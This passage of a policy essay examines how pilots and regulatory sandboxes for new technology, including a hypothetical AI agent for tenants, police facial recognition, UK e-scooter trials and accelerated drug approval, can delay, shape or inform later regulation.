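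Job seekers valued the appeal, the choice of a human assessment and the audit about as much when the system made few errors as when it made many. Wang and colleagues conclude that people may value such procedures partly for their own sake. An operator could therefore use a visible safeguard to make a poor system more acceptable. The job seekers also responded strongly to the error rate, a figure that a pilot can supply. They had no reason to doubt the rate they were shown, but real tenants might not believe one published by the city that bought the agent.

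People may also trust a familiar operator regardless of its competence. In *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues gave 4,200 American adults different descriptions of AI in policing. Respondents trusted a local sheriff's office with the AI more than they trusted the FBI. Whether the agency had the resources and expertise to use the AI properly made no detectable difference to their trust. A city council running a pilot might benefit from the same preference for local bodies, even if its staff could not supervise the agent.

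Respondents in these three experiments were not told that a system had already passed a pilot or that the organisers had consulted the public, so the experiments did not test whether a staged pilot with public engagement raises acceptance. The British debate on GM crops is a reason not to assume that it does, since participants who learned more became more worried about some risks as well as more open to some benefits.

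### Openness about failures

Supporters of pilots often argue that an organisation earns trust by admitting what went wrong, and some evidence supports this. Schwindt-Drews and colleagues cite driving research in which people who experienced a system's limits, such as an unexplained request to take over, did not accept it any less. Concealment can also harm an organisation. It contributed to Cruise's loss of its permits, although the regulator also considered the cars unsafe. Utah's medical board complained about learning late of the prescription pilot.

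Margalit and Raviv's experiment provides the clearest evidence on the other side. Workers who read experts' comments about the risks of AI, such as racial bias, became less willing to let governments use it, and the effect was still measurable days later. Comments about benefits had the opposite effect, even on people who were sceptical at first. People seem to take in bad news about AI much as they take in good news, so a report full of the agent's errors would probably reduce trust in the agent, as it should if the errors are real.

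The argument for openness is mainly about trust in whoever publishes the report, which Margalit and Raviv did not measure. A city could test it by sending the full report, including failures, to a random half of its residents a month before the rest. During that month, it would survey both groups, with separate questions about the agent, the council and the regulator. A second survey six months later would show whether opinion had shifted again, but it could not fairly compare the two groups because everyone would have received the report. The city should include landlords and tenants who never used the agent, since the ride studies cannot show how non-users would react.

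## Can a pilot delay or replace regulation?

If a report on the tenants' agent showed problems, the council could fix the agent, limit it, close it down, or put off the decision by extending the pilot for a year. Critics fear that pilots will be extended repeatedly while more people use the technology, and that the law they were supposed to inform will never be passed. Two long-running British trials, of police facial recognition and rental e-scooters, are test cases for this concern.

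### How a trial can take the place of a rule

An end date is meant to make ministers choose between passing a permanent law and closing the service, but they can usually renew the pilot's permission instead. A law takes up parliamentary time and creates opponents, and closing the service annoys its users, while an extension may need only a signature. Ministers have the same options at the next deadline, so a service can run for years on temporary permission.

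Meanwhile, people come to depend on the pilot. After three years with the agent, the city may have cut the housing officers who used to write the letters, and the supplier may have hired staff to serve the contract. Closing the pilot would then mean rebuilding the old service, so the entrenchment Collingridge warned about would have happened during the pilot.

Waivers can weaken a protection without a general debate about it. Suppose the law required a qualified officer to approve every payment plan. Politicians would have to argue publicly for repealing that rule, but an official could exempt a supplier just by granting its application. If every supplier obtained the same exemption and officials kept renewing it, the rule would protect hardly anyone, even though it was still law.

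Participating firms can also shape what the regulator learns. They hold the logs, decide which problems to mention, and explain the technology to officials who may have few other sources of information. Tenants who never noticed an error and firms that stayed out of the trial don't have this contact with the regulator. Even if nobody lies or breaks a rule, a pilot can move a regulator toward what economists call *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

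### Police facial recognition

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a police watch list. London's Metropolitan Police tested it ten times between 2016 and 2019, and South Wales Police ran field trials in the same period. The Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group (2019), which advises the government, responded to the trials with ethical principles. The London Policing Ethics Panel, set up by the mayor, reviewed the London trials twice.

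Mayor of London's *Ethics Panel sets out future framework for facial recognition software* (2019) gives the panel's five conditions for further use:

- The benefits to public safety outweigh any public distrust.
- Evidence shows that the technology will not produce gender or racial bias in policing.
- Someone assesses and authorises each deployment as necessary and proportionate.
- Operators understand the risks and know that they are accountable.
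- The force and the mayor's policing office write strict guidelines.

The panel also advised the force to hold no more trials until it had reviewed two technical evaluations and was confident of meeting the conditions. But the panel could only advise, and by then all ten trials were over. The force had already acted on earlier advice to publish information about the trials.

For *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, Fussey and Murray (2019) watched six of the trials from the control rooms. The system produced 42 matches that they could analyse. Officers dismissed 16 as not credible and tried to stop someone in the other 26 cases, but lost four people in the crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 showed that 14 matches were wrong and eight were right. The force attacked the findings (Thompson, *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five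 cases*, 2019), although it had not taken the chance to reply to a draft.

The design of the trials was a bigger problem for later regulation than the error rate. The police focused on technical performance and had no clear plan for testing whether the cameras helped them do their job. They also ran the trials as real operations. Fussey and Murray point out that a police officer may find it suspicious when someone avoids the cameras, which in a research project would just mean declining to take part.

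Parliament had passed no law specifically authorising the cameras, so the police relied on their general powers. Fussey and Murray thought it highly possible that a court would find the trials unlawful. A sandbox might have waived a rule for the police, but nobody had done so for these trials.

A court soon considered the same problem in Wales. Ed Bridges believed that South Wales Police had scanned his face while he was Christmas shopping and again at a peaceful protest against the arms trade (AI Now Institute, 2023). In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour. It held that the force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watch list and where to place the cameras, and that the force had not done enough to check the software for bias. Police forces could keep using facial recognition under tighter policies. The Metropolitan Police had already moved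 from trials to regular use in January 2020.

The judgment in Bridges's case changed the content of police rules, and it had more effect than the ethics panel, the independent evaluation or the force's own data. The trials' measurements did not lead to the judgment, and the case reached court in May 2019, before Fussey and Murray published.

### More cameras before the law

Two later pilots suggest that results had little effect on whether the police kept using facial recognition. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition cameras fixed to lampposts and buildings in Croydon, south London. According to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*, the police scanned 470,000 people, made 173 arrests and recorded one false alert. The force then made the cameras part of its regular operations.

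British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations between February and July 2026. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports that the system produced one alert, which was false, and that no arrests resulted directly from the trial. The trial cost more than £320,000. In August the force extended it to the Underground, so this pilot led to more use, as did the pilot with 173 arrests.

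The Croydon figures are good evidence that the technology finds wanted people far more accurately than in 2019, but weaker evidence that it reduces crime. Crime in the area fell 10.5% from a year earlier, but the police had chosen Croydon partly for its high crime rate, and an unusually high rate often falls without any intervention. A similar district without cameras would have provided a comparison.

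Some checks did work. Essex Police paused its use of facial recognition in March 2026 over accuracy and bias, then revised its procedures, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. In April the High Court rejected a challenge from the campaigner Silkie Carlo and a man whom the London system had mistaken for his brother. The court found that the Metropolitan Police's revised policy set sufficient limits.

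Legislation has moved more slowly than deployment. The government consulted on a new legal framework from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. In January, while the consultation was still open, it committed more than £26 million to a national facial recognition system and £11.6 million to live facial recognition (Biometric Update's *Live facial recognition procurement under scrutiny in UK policing inquiry*). British Transport Police began its trial the day before the consultation closed. The government had promised to respond within 12 weeks of the closing date but took nearly 38.

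In its consultation response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office promises a statute with specific powers and duties, and an independent body to enforce standards. In extreme cases, the body could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026)). The government plans to include the framework in its Police Reform Bill, which it had not introduced by mid-November. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the plan but asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, and whether the new body would have enough resources.

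Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, wants the government to halt expansion until the safeguards exist. This would make expansion depend on safeguards, a condition the trials lacked. But the police can argue that a halt would mean fewer arrests for serious crimes, and that two courts have now examined the practice without forbidding it.

Scotland's police had not introduced live facial recognition, so comparing it with England and Wales helps show whether the trials there delayed a law. In May 2026 the Scottish biometrics commissioner, Brian Plastow, urged ministers to legislate first, and accused England and Wales of putting "the cart before the horse". The justice secretary replied that it would be premature to commit to primary legislation, as Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* reports. Scotland therefore has neither police live facial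 recognition nor a specific law on it. This suggests that the English and Welsh trials did less to delay legislation than to let the police proceed without it. The technology's growing use may even have made a law more urgent, both for opponents who want limits and for police forces that want legal certainty.

Of the four ways a pilot can work against later rules, dependence fits this case best. Ministers are now designing a law around a technology they have already bought and publicly praised, so a ban is very unlikely. The influence of participants is also a concern, although the main participant here is a public body, the Metropolitan Police. It ran the Croydon cameras and published the results, which the Home Office repeated when it announced the new law.

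### Eight years of e-scooter trials

England's e-scooter trials look much more like a planned way for regulators to learn. In July 2020 the transport department changed the rules so that towns could host rental schemes. It exempted trial scooters from vehicle registration and type approval, and riders from wearing motorcycle helmets, but still required insurance and a driving licence. Private e-scooters remained illegal on public roads. The department made the exemptions public, applied them to every approved scheme and took account of a consultation, so its use of waivers was fairly narrow.

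The trials were due to end in November 2021. Department for Transport's *Rental e-scooter trials* (2025) lists five extensions.

| Extended to | Official reason |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | The pandemic had slowed the start, so the department needed more time to gather evidence |
| November 2022 | The department had issued new safety guidance |
| May 2024 | The department wanted to consider what further evidence it might need |
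| May 2026 | It wanted to build on what it had learned about use, safety, the environment and travel after the pandemic |
| May 2028 | It wanted to fill gaps on safety, local conditions and the government's wider aims |

A trial planned for about 16 months will thus last almost eight years. The department published a national evaluation in December 2022 and expected a second to finish in 2026. The government decided it wanted a law without waiting for either evaluation. London Councils (2022), which represents the capital's boroughs, welcomed news of planned legislation before the first evaluation appeared.

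The later extensions are partly defensible. Travel in the first year of a pandemic is a poor guide to normal travel, and serious injuries are rare enough that measuring them takes a lot of data. Transport for London's *TfL publishes new data showing continued success of London’s e-scooter trial* reports a serious injury on 0.0007% of trips in the year to September 2025, or about 14 people in just over two million trips. A small trial could easily have missed a difference between two types of scooter.

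More rental data cannot settle what to do about private scooters, whose owners choose their own machines and receive no training from an operator. Rental firms in London limit speed to 12.5 miles per hour and control parking by satellite positioning, but the rental trials don't cover someone who buys a faster scooter online. While ministers wait for better evidence about rentals, private scooters remain common and have no legal standards.

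Users and companies now have a lot to lose if the trials end. Moe-Gjerde, writing for the operator Voi in *Six years of dithering*, says that more than 2.2 million people have used its scooters in 18 towns and cities and that it has invested over £100 million in Britain. She asks the government to make the trials permanent. Dependence on the trials has made them harder to end, as the theory predicts. But capture does not explain the delay, because Voi wants legislation and says that temporary permission has held back its investment.

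Transport for London published its data with the operators, which gave them an unusual chance to shape the evidence. The figures may well be accurate, but a regulator would still want hospital records and reports from disabled pedestrians, who have no commercial reason to call the trial a success.

An Act passed in April 2026 lets ministers set up licensing for shared bicycles and similar vehicles. In November the government consulted on licences for shared e-bikes, with compulsory plans for parking and antisocial riding. News Anyway's *DfT proposes licensing for shared e-bike schemes in England* (2026) reports that rental e-scooters would probably come under the same system, but that separate legislation must legalise them first and ministers are waiting for parliamentary time. In early December, Transport for London still described its trial as evidence for future decisions on legislation.

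The government has now proposed detailed licensing rules for shared e-bikes, which did not need a trial, before legalising the e-scooters it has studied since 2020. Companies put the e-bikes on the streets legally, and by December 2024 London's councils and transport authority were complaining that operators exceeded agreed fleet sizes. Nuisance on the pavement seems to have influenced ministers more than trial data did, much as stopped cars did in San Francisco. For e-scooters, the trials merit "findings cited" at most until a bill appears.

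### The argument over AI waivers

The SANDBOX Act, Senator Cruz's bill to let AI companies apply for federal waivers lasting up to ten years in total, raises the same worries. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, opposes the bill in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, calling it "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". In its view, the promise of innovation distracts from a transfer of power. Rules made by Congress and federal agencies would formally remain, but officials would waive them for one company after another.

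The sponsors argue that companies and regulators need room to learn. A rule written for human professionals may accidentally forbid a safe AI product, and regulators cannot see how a product performs if the rule keeps it off the market. In Utah's prescription pilot, for example, the state could observe automated renewals only by agreeing not to enforce its licensing rules. Congress could then use the bill's annual reports to change an outdated rule for everyone.

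Both arguments have force, but the e-scooter trials show why the breadth of a waiver matters. Ministers relaxed a short list of rules and kept the insurance requirement, so an injured pedestrian could still claim. Under the American bill, the company would propose which rule to set aside. It would have an incentive to choose the most expensive rule to follow, which may also be the one that protects people best. Congress would receive an annual report but would not have to vote. A ten-year waiver would also last longer than the whole e-scooter trial, and an AI company might replace its model many times in that period. These objections apply more strongly to long, open-ended waivers than to a two-year test of one named rule.

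### The cost of requiring a pilot

Some critics have the opposite worry, that governments will make pilots compulsory and keep useful technology from people who need it. If the tenants' agent did get heating repaired sooner, some tenants outside the pilot would go cold each winter it continued. Officials hear more readily about harm caused by a product than harm caused by its absence, so they have a reason to ask for another study. American drone companies have already waited like this for a general rule.

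Compulsory pilots can also favour large firms. Suppose a regulator demanded 30,000 cases without serious harm, enough to put the likely rate below 1 in 10,000. A start-up serving one city with 20,000 cases a year would need 18 months to reach that number, while a supplier serving ten such cities would need less than two months. The larger firm could also afford lawyers, auditors and a long period without a permanent contract.

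London's scooter market partly supports this concern. City AM's *Forest and Bolt to swerve TfL’s e-scooter trial* reported that Forest, Bolt and Dott were unlikely to bid for the third phase, and the existing operators, Lime and Voi, went on to run it. The trial's rules were not the only reason, since demand was also weak. Lime could treat scooters as a small extra cost beside its large bicycle business, but a newcomer could not.

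This objection is strongest where harm is minor and easy to reverse. A tool that only corrects the spelling in tenants' letters hardly needs a pilot. The objection is weaker for an agent that can commit a tenant to a debt, because a company that skips the pilot shifts the burden of discovering errors onto people who did not agree to it.

### When is an extension justified?

An extension is easiest to defend when the organisers can name an unanswered question, explain why more time will answer it, and say which result would change their decision. The first e-scooter extension nearly meets this standard, because the pandemic had delayed the trials and the government asked for four more months. For the fifth, the department identifies real gaps in the evidence, but it says it wants to learn "how to legislate" and has not said what safety finding would make it abandon legalisation. The main decision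 appears to have been made, so ministers could legislate now and leave speed limits or parking rules to later regulations.

The extension of the railway police trial is harder to justify. A transport official described it as a step in understanding how the technology "can be used on the London Underground". That wording implies that it should be used, even though half a million scans had led to no arrests. The Underground may well give different results, but the police could have said in advance how many correct matches would justify the cost and intrusion.

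Growth during an extension is another warning sign. A city that needs six more months to compare error rates can keep the agent limited to 200 tenants. If it adds 2,000 more, it is rolling out the service while calling it a trial, and each new user makes a later refusal harder. Supporters have to make their case in public if permission lapses unless the council votes to renew it, but they can get what they want through delay if the service continues by default.

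## How must a pilot be designed for its results to reach the rules?

An end date forces politicians to decide, but they can decide without looking at the results. In *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) reports that temporary laws rose from 3.5% of the legislation passed by Israel's first parliament to 15.4% in its nineteenth, and that most of those studied expired. But the findings cast doubt on whether legislators use such laws to experiment and improve regulation. Organisers who want a trial to change a rule therefore have to arrange more than an end date in advance.

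### Planned adaptation

In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) examined 32 American initiatives for revising rules, mostly on the environment, health and safety. They found only five in which policymakers had both committed to a later review and arranged to gather new evidence for it. In six others, agencies had promised regular reviews, but the researchers could not confirm that any had taken place. The highway safety agency did publish studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no rule that it had adjusted as a result.

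A scheduled review can prompt new research as well as draw on existing research. McCray and colleagues argue that researchers and funders have little reason to study a question that officials treat as closed. In 1977 the US Congress told the EPA to review its main air-quality limits every five years, and it later funded a ten-year research programme on airborne particles to inform the coming reviews. As studies linked smaller particles to the worst health effects, the EPA moved from measuring total particles to limiting those under 10 micrometres and then those under 2.5.

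In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who change the rule. Outsiders, often Congress, usually had to impose this arrangement on the agency. Because the five cases were chosen to fit a definition, they cannot prove that these features produce better rules, but they are a reason not to let an agency design its own duty to learn from evidence.

The table divides the route from trial to rule into eight choices, with one way to make each of them for the tenants' agent.

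| Design choice | The tenants' agent |
|---|---|
| Named decision and decision-maker | The housing minister will decide by a set date whether agents may agree payment plans without an officer's approval. |
| Thresholds published in advance | Before the first tenant joins, the minister publishes the error rate above which the answer is no. |
| Typical sites | The ministry draws offices by lot, including some with poor records and few staff. |
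| Independent evaluator | The ministry, not the supplier, chooses and pays the evaluators, who receive the logs directly. |
| Publication of failures | The evaluators publish all results on a fixed date, including those of abandoned stages. |
| Power to stop | A named official can switch the agent off the same day. |
| End date | Permission lapses after a year unless the council votes to renew it. |
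| Duty to respond | The minister answers each finding within 90 days and gives reasons for any rule left unchanged. |

### Before anyone uses the system

*Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (Ranchordás, 2021) examines laws that let governments suspend a rule for some people or places to test an alternative. Such laws generally have to state the experiment's objectives, duration and evaluation criteria, but governments often neglect these requirements. In 2019 the French Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, reviewed two decades of experiments. It found contradictory objectives, badly constructed samples and measures that authorities had extended before evaluating them. Some experiments had merely supported decisions that officials had already made. Naming the decision and the threshold in advance would not make a minister more open to the results, but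 it would let others see when the minister ignored them.

Two Dutch experiments show why the choice of sites matters. In 2012 the government let dentists across the country set their own prices, which left no comparison group. It ended the experiment early under political pressure. Another experiment let universities treat doctoral researchers as scholarship students instead of employees. Only one university took part, so nobody can tell whether the scholarships or something else about that university caused the results.

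Ranchordás argues that bad design can also make an experiment unlawful. A government needs a justification for applying different rules to similar people, and an experiment from which nothing can be learned does not provide one. If courts accept this argument, a firm left out of a badly designed AI sandbox could challenge the whole scheme.

Choosing the threshold is harder than publishing it, as early drug approval shows. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted some drugs *accelerated approval* on indirect evidence, such as shrinking tumours. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to verify that patients benefit. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, studied 102 uses of cancer drugs that moved from accelerated to full approval. Only 34 of the confirmatory trials showed that patients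 lived longer. Some of the others may have improved patients' lives in different ways, but the FDA often accepted indirect measures for full approval too. A housing pilot would repeat this weakness if officers' agreement with the agent were enough to pass every stage and nobody counted wrongful evictions.

Organisers should also start collecting the evidence for the next gate before they widen use. Tibau and colleagues found that drugs took a median of 2.8 years to reach full approval if their confirmatory trial was already under way when the FDA first approved them, and 5.6 years if not. Differences between the drugs may explain part of the gap, since those with weaker early results also took longer. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA power to require that confirmatory trials start before the first approval or soon after it.

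### Europe's adaptive pathways pilot

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) tried to plan in advance how new evidence would change a medicine's authorisation. Under its *adaptive pathways* approach, regulators would first authorise a medicine for the small group of patients most likely to benefit, then widen or restrict that group as evidence arrived. *Lessons of the Past* (Oye, 2016) links this kind of licensing to closer observation of patients after approval, using registries and electronic health records. Companies would agree their follow-up studies in advance with regulators and with the bodies that advise health services on which medicines to pay for. The plan would become legally binding once regulators authorised the medicine.

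The agency began piloting the approach in March 2014. According to EMA's *Adaptive pathways*, it received 62 applications, held detailed meetings on 18 and took six to formal joint advice. It considered most of the proposals unsuitable. The pilot showed that regulators, companies and health services could agree on a plan, but it could not show whether companies would carry it out, because the medicines were still in development.

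Critics focused on that gap. The German Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care's *Adaptive pathways* (2016) objected that the approach depended on drawing sound conclusions from data on everyday care, but the agency had no proposals of its own for doing so. At a meeting described in EMA's *Adaptive Pathways Workshop*, the consumer organisation BEUC doubted that doctors would prescribe a restricted medicine only to the intended patients. An AI supplier would have the same difficulty keeping a general-purpose assistant to its permitted tasks.

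The agency also published too little to settle the argument. Tom Jefferson, a researcher at the medical evidence network Cochrane, wrote that nobody could assess the approach without knowing the pilot's methods, which were not available. The drug bulletin Prescrire complained of a lack of real information and called the pilot a failure.

### Evaluators who do not answer to the operator

American transport safety offers a strong case for an independent evaluator. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, was once part of the transport department, as is the FAA, which certifies aircraft. In 1974, after cargo doors on some DC-10 airliners failed in flight, critics charged that the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House had resisted the board's recommendations. Congress made the board independent the following year. It has since issued more than 10,000 recommendations,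 and the responsible authorities have carried out over 80% of them, according to McCray and colleagues. Many may have been easy to accept, but this record still contrasts sharply with that of the FAA's own drone pilots, whose lessons GAO could not trace to any finished rule.

Independence also makes it easier to publish failures. Buscemi and colleagues cite a review of ten years of financial sandboxes that found little evidence that benefits to participating firms had improved the wider regulatory system. They conclude that organisers must keep negative results and report them in a comparable form. If each firm reports only what worked, a regulator cannot see when several firms have met the same problem.

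### Power to stop, an end date and a duty to respond

A regulator needs a quick procedure for acting on bad results as well as the legal power to do so. The FDA could always withdraw an accelerated approval, but *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* describes the original process as lengthy and unduly constrained by law. Congress simplified it in December 2022, but withdrawals had already become faster. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* reports that the time taken to withdraw a drug without proven benefit fell from 9.9 years for drugs approved in 2013 to 3.6 years for those approved in 2017. At that pace, a drug approved in 2017 would have left the market by 2021, before the new law, so other pressures must have helped.

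European regulators reassess a medicine's conditional approval every year, but it can still last a long time. Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)*, followed 26 cancer medicines until March 2025. By then, ten had gained standard approval, two had left the market and 14 were still conditional. Four of those 14 had passed the last deadline for their follow-up studies, one by three years. The other ten were not late, because regulators had set deadlines as much as seven and a half years after approval, which is too generous to put much pressure on anyone.

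A duty to respond seems to work better as a deadline for one named rule, which outsiders can enforce in court, than as a general instruction. The EPA repeatedly missed the five-year schedule for its air-quality reviews, and it began several only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to proceed. But it completed reviews for all six pollutants, tightening some limits and relaxing others. Several presidents also told agencies in general terms to re-examine their old rules, but there is almost no public record of the results.

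Regulators have legitimate reasons to resist such duties. Companies are less willing to invest in complying with a rule that may soon change, and officials with small budgets would rather write new rules than reopen old ones. The duty in the table allows for this by letting the minister keep the rule unchanged, as long as the minister explains why.

### What a pilot is worth if officials ignore it

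The following figures are illustrative. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system would cause harm costing 100 units if everyone used it, and that a pilot would detect the problem half the time. If officials always act on the finding and prevent the harm, the pilot's value before its own costs is:

0.10 × 0.50 × 100 = 5 units

If officials act only 27% of the time, the rate at which American cities adopted the messages they had tested, the value falls to 5 × 0.27 = 1.35 units. Officials might act more often on a warning of danger than on a better message, or less often if an industry fights the change. Either way, doubling the chance of action adds as much value as doubling the chance of detection, and requiring officials to respond probably costs less than running a much larger trial.

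This calculation leaves out three drawbacks of a pilot. First, some of the harm happens during the pilot. If 200 of 3,000 tenants take part, they suffer about 7 of the 100 units before anyone can act. Second, a pilot can raise a false alarm. Suppose it does so for 10% of harmless systems, and that stopping one loses benefits worth 20 units. Third, suppose the pilot delays the service by six months, and that each month of delay loses 0.25 units.

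| Units | Officials always act | Officials act 27% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | 5.00 | 1.35 |
| Harm during the pilot | −0.33 | −0.09 |
| False alarms | −1.80 | −0.49 |
| Delay | −1.50 | −1.50 |
| Total before running costs | 1.37 | −0.73 |

The loss from delay is the same whether or not officials act, so on these figures the pilot is worth running only if they act more than about 52% of the time. The calculation leaves out other effects that could make the pilot more or less worthwhile. Good findings might persuade officials to allow a system they would have banned, and other cities could use the results, but ordinary monitoring might have caught part of the harm without a pilot.

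Both delaying cancer drugs and approving them early can have serious downsides. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimate that accelerated approval gave about 179,000 patients in Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people, earlier access to new treatments. They estimate that those patients together gained about 76,000 years of life that they would have lost if the FDA had waited. However, three approvals accounted for 68% of the gain, and 17% of the patients received drugs for uses that were later withdrawn.

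### When the model changes before the rule does

A drug remains the same substance throughout its follow-up trial. The cancer drugs that gained full approval took a median of 3.1 years to get it. A supplier that replaced its AI model every six months would go through six replacements in that time, so a regulator has to decide what its approval covers.

| Unit of approval | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
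| One version of a model | The evidence describes exactly what the regulator approved | The approval is out of date within months |
| The developer | The approval survives a new model | A good record with one model does not guarantee the next, and the city also shapes how the agent behaves |
| One use, with fixed limits on what the system may do | The approval survives a new model and matches the question a rule has to answer | A new model may behave differently within the same limits |

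The most workable choice is probably to approve the use and set tests that every new version must pass. For example, the minister could allow agents to agree payment plans up to a certain sum. A replacement model would take over only after passing the same test cases, and would start with a small group of tenants if its results differed much from the old model's. The MHRA is exploring a similar approach for medical devices, using advance plans for updates.

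According to Buscemi and colleagues, it is not yet settled when a change counts as a "substantial modification" under the EU's AI Act and so requires a new assessment. They also find no agreement on what level of bias, robustness or accuracy is acceptable for a given use. Rule-makers will often have to publish a threshold for a pilot before they are confident that the threshold is right.

Deckenbrunnen and colleagues warn that fixing requirements too early can cut off the learning that would improve them. They distinguish legislation, the more detailed standards and implementing rules beneath it, and the technical tests that developers run. This distinction suggests a way to publish firm thresholds that can still be revised. A statute could give every tenant the right to have an officer reverse a payment plan, while guidance could set the maximum error rate and the regulator could update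 the test cases for each new model.

Some findings also last longer than others. An error rate applies to one version of the model, but if a pilot finds that officers approve the agent's drafts without reading them, that problem may well persist through several new models, and could get worse as officers come to trust a better one. Pilots of fast-changing systems should therefore devote much of their effort to studying how people and procedures respond. Regulators also need a way to reopen a rule between scheduled reviews, much as an air accident triggers an investigation.

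### Pilots across borders

One country's pilot can bind another only if both have agreed to that in law. The EU's system for approving medicines offers a partial model. The European Commission authorises a medicine for the whole EU, but each country decides whether its health service will pay for it. Spain had agreed to fund 22 of the 26 conditionally approved cancer medicines by December 2025, after a median of 2.4 years. Governments could divide decisions about AI similarly. They could assess a model's general safety together and decide locally how it may be used in housing or schools.

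A pilot can inform other countries without binding them if they use the same version and measure the same things. Buscemi and colleagues point out that countries may turn the same legal requirement into different tests, which makes their results hard to compare. Results also depend on local conditions. Spanish officials could learn little from a British error rate for eviction deadlines, because both the language and the deadlines differ in Spain, but they could learn a lot from a finding that British officers had stopped checking the agent's work.

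Countries can also share the cost of evidence while keeping control of their own rules. Nine government agencies, two of them Canadian, paid for a 2008 scientific review of vitamin D and calcium. Several governments could fund one evaluation of a widely used model in the same way. If a developer stops a pilot in one country because of a serious fault, governments could also require it to tell regulators wherever it sells the same model.

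To make findings binding across borders, governments would need something closer to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, which McCray and colleagues cite as a treaty with provisions for adapting to new information. That treaty covers named chemicals, so governments can tell whether a substance falls under it. They would find it much harder to agree whether an updated AI model is still the one another country tested.
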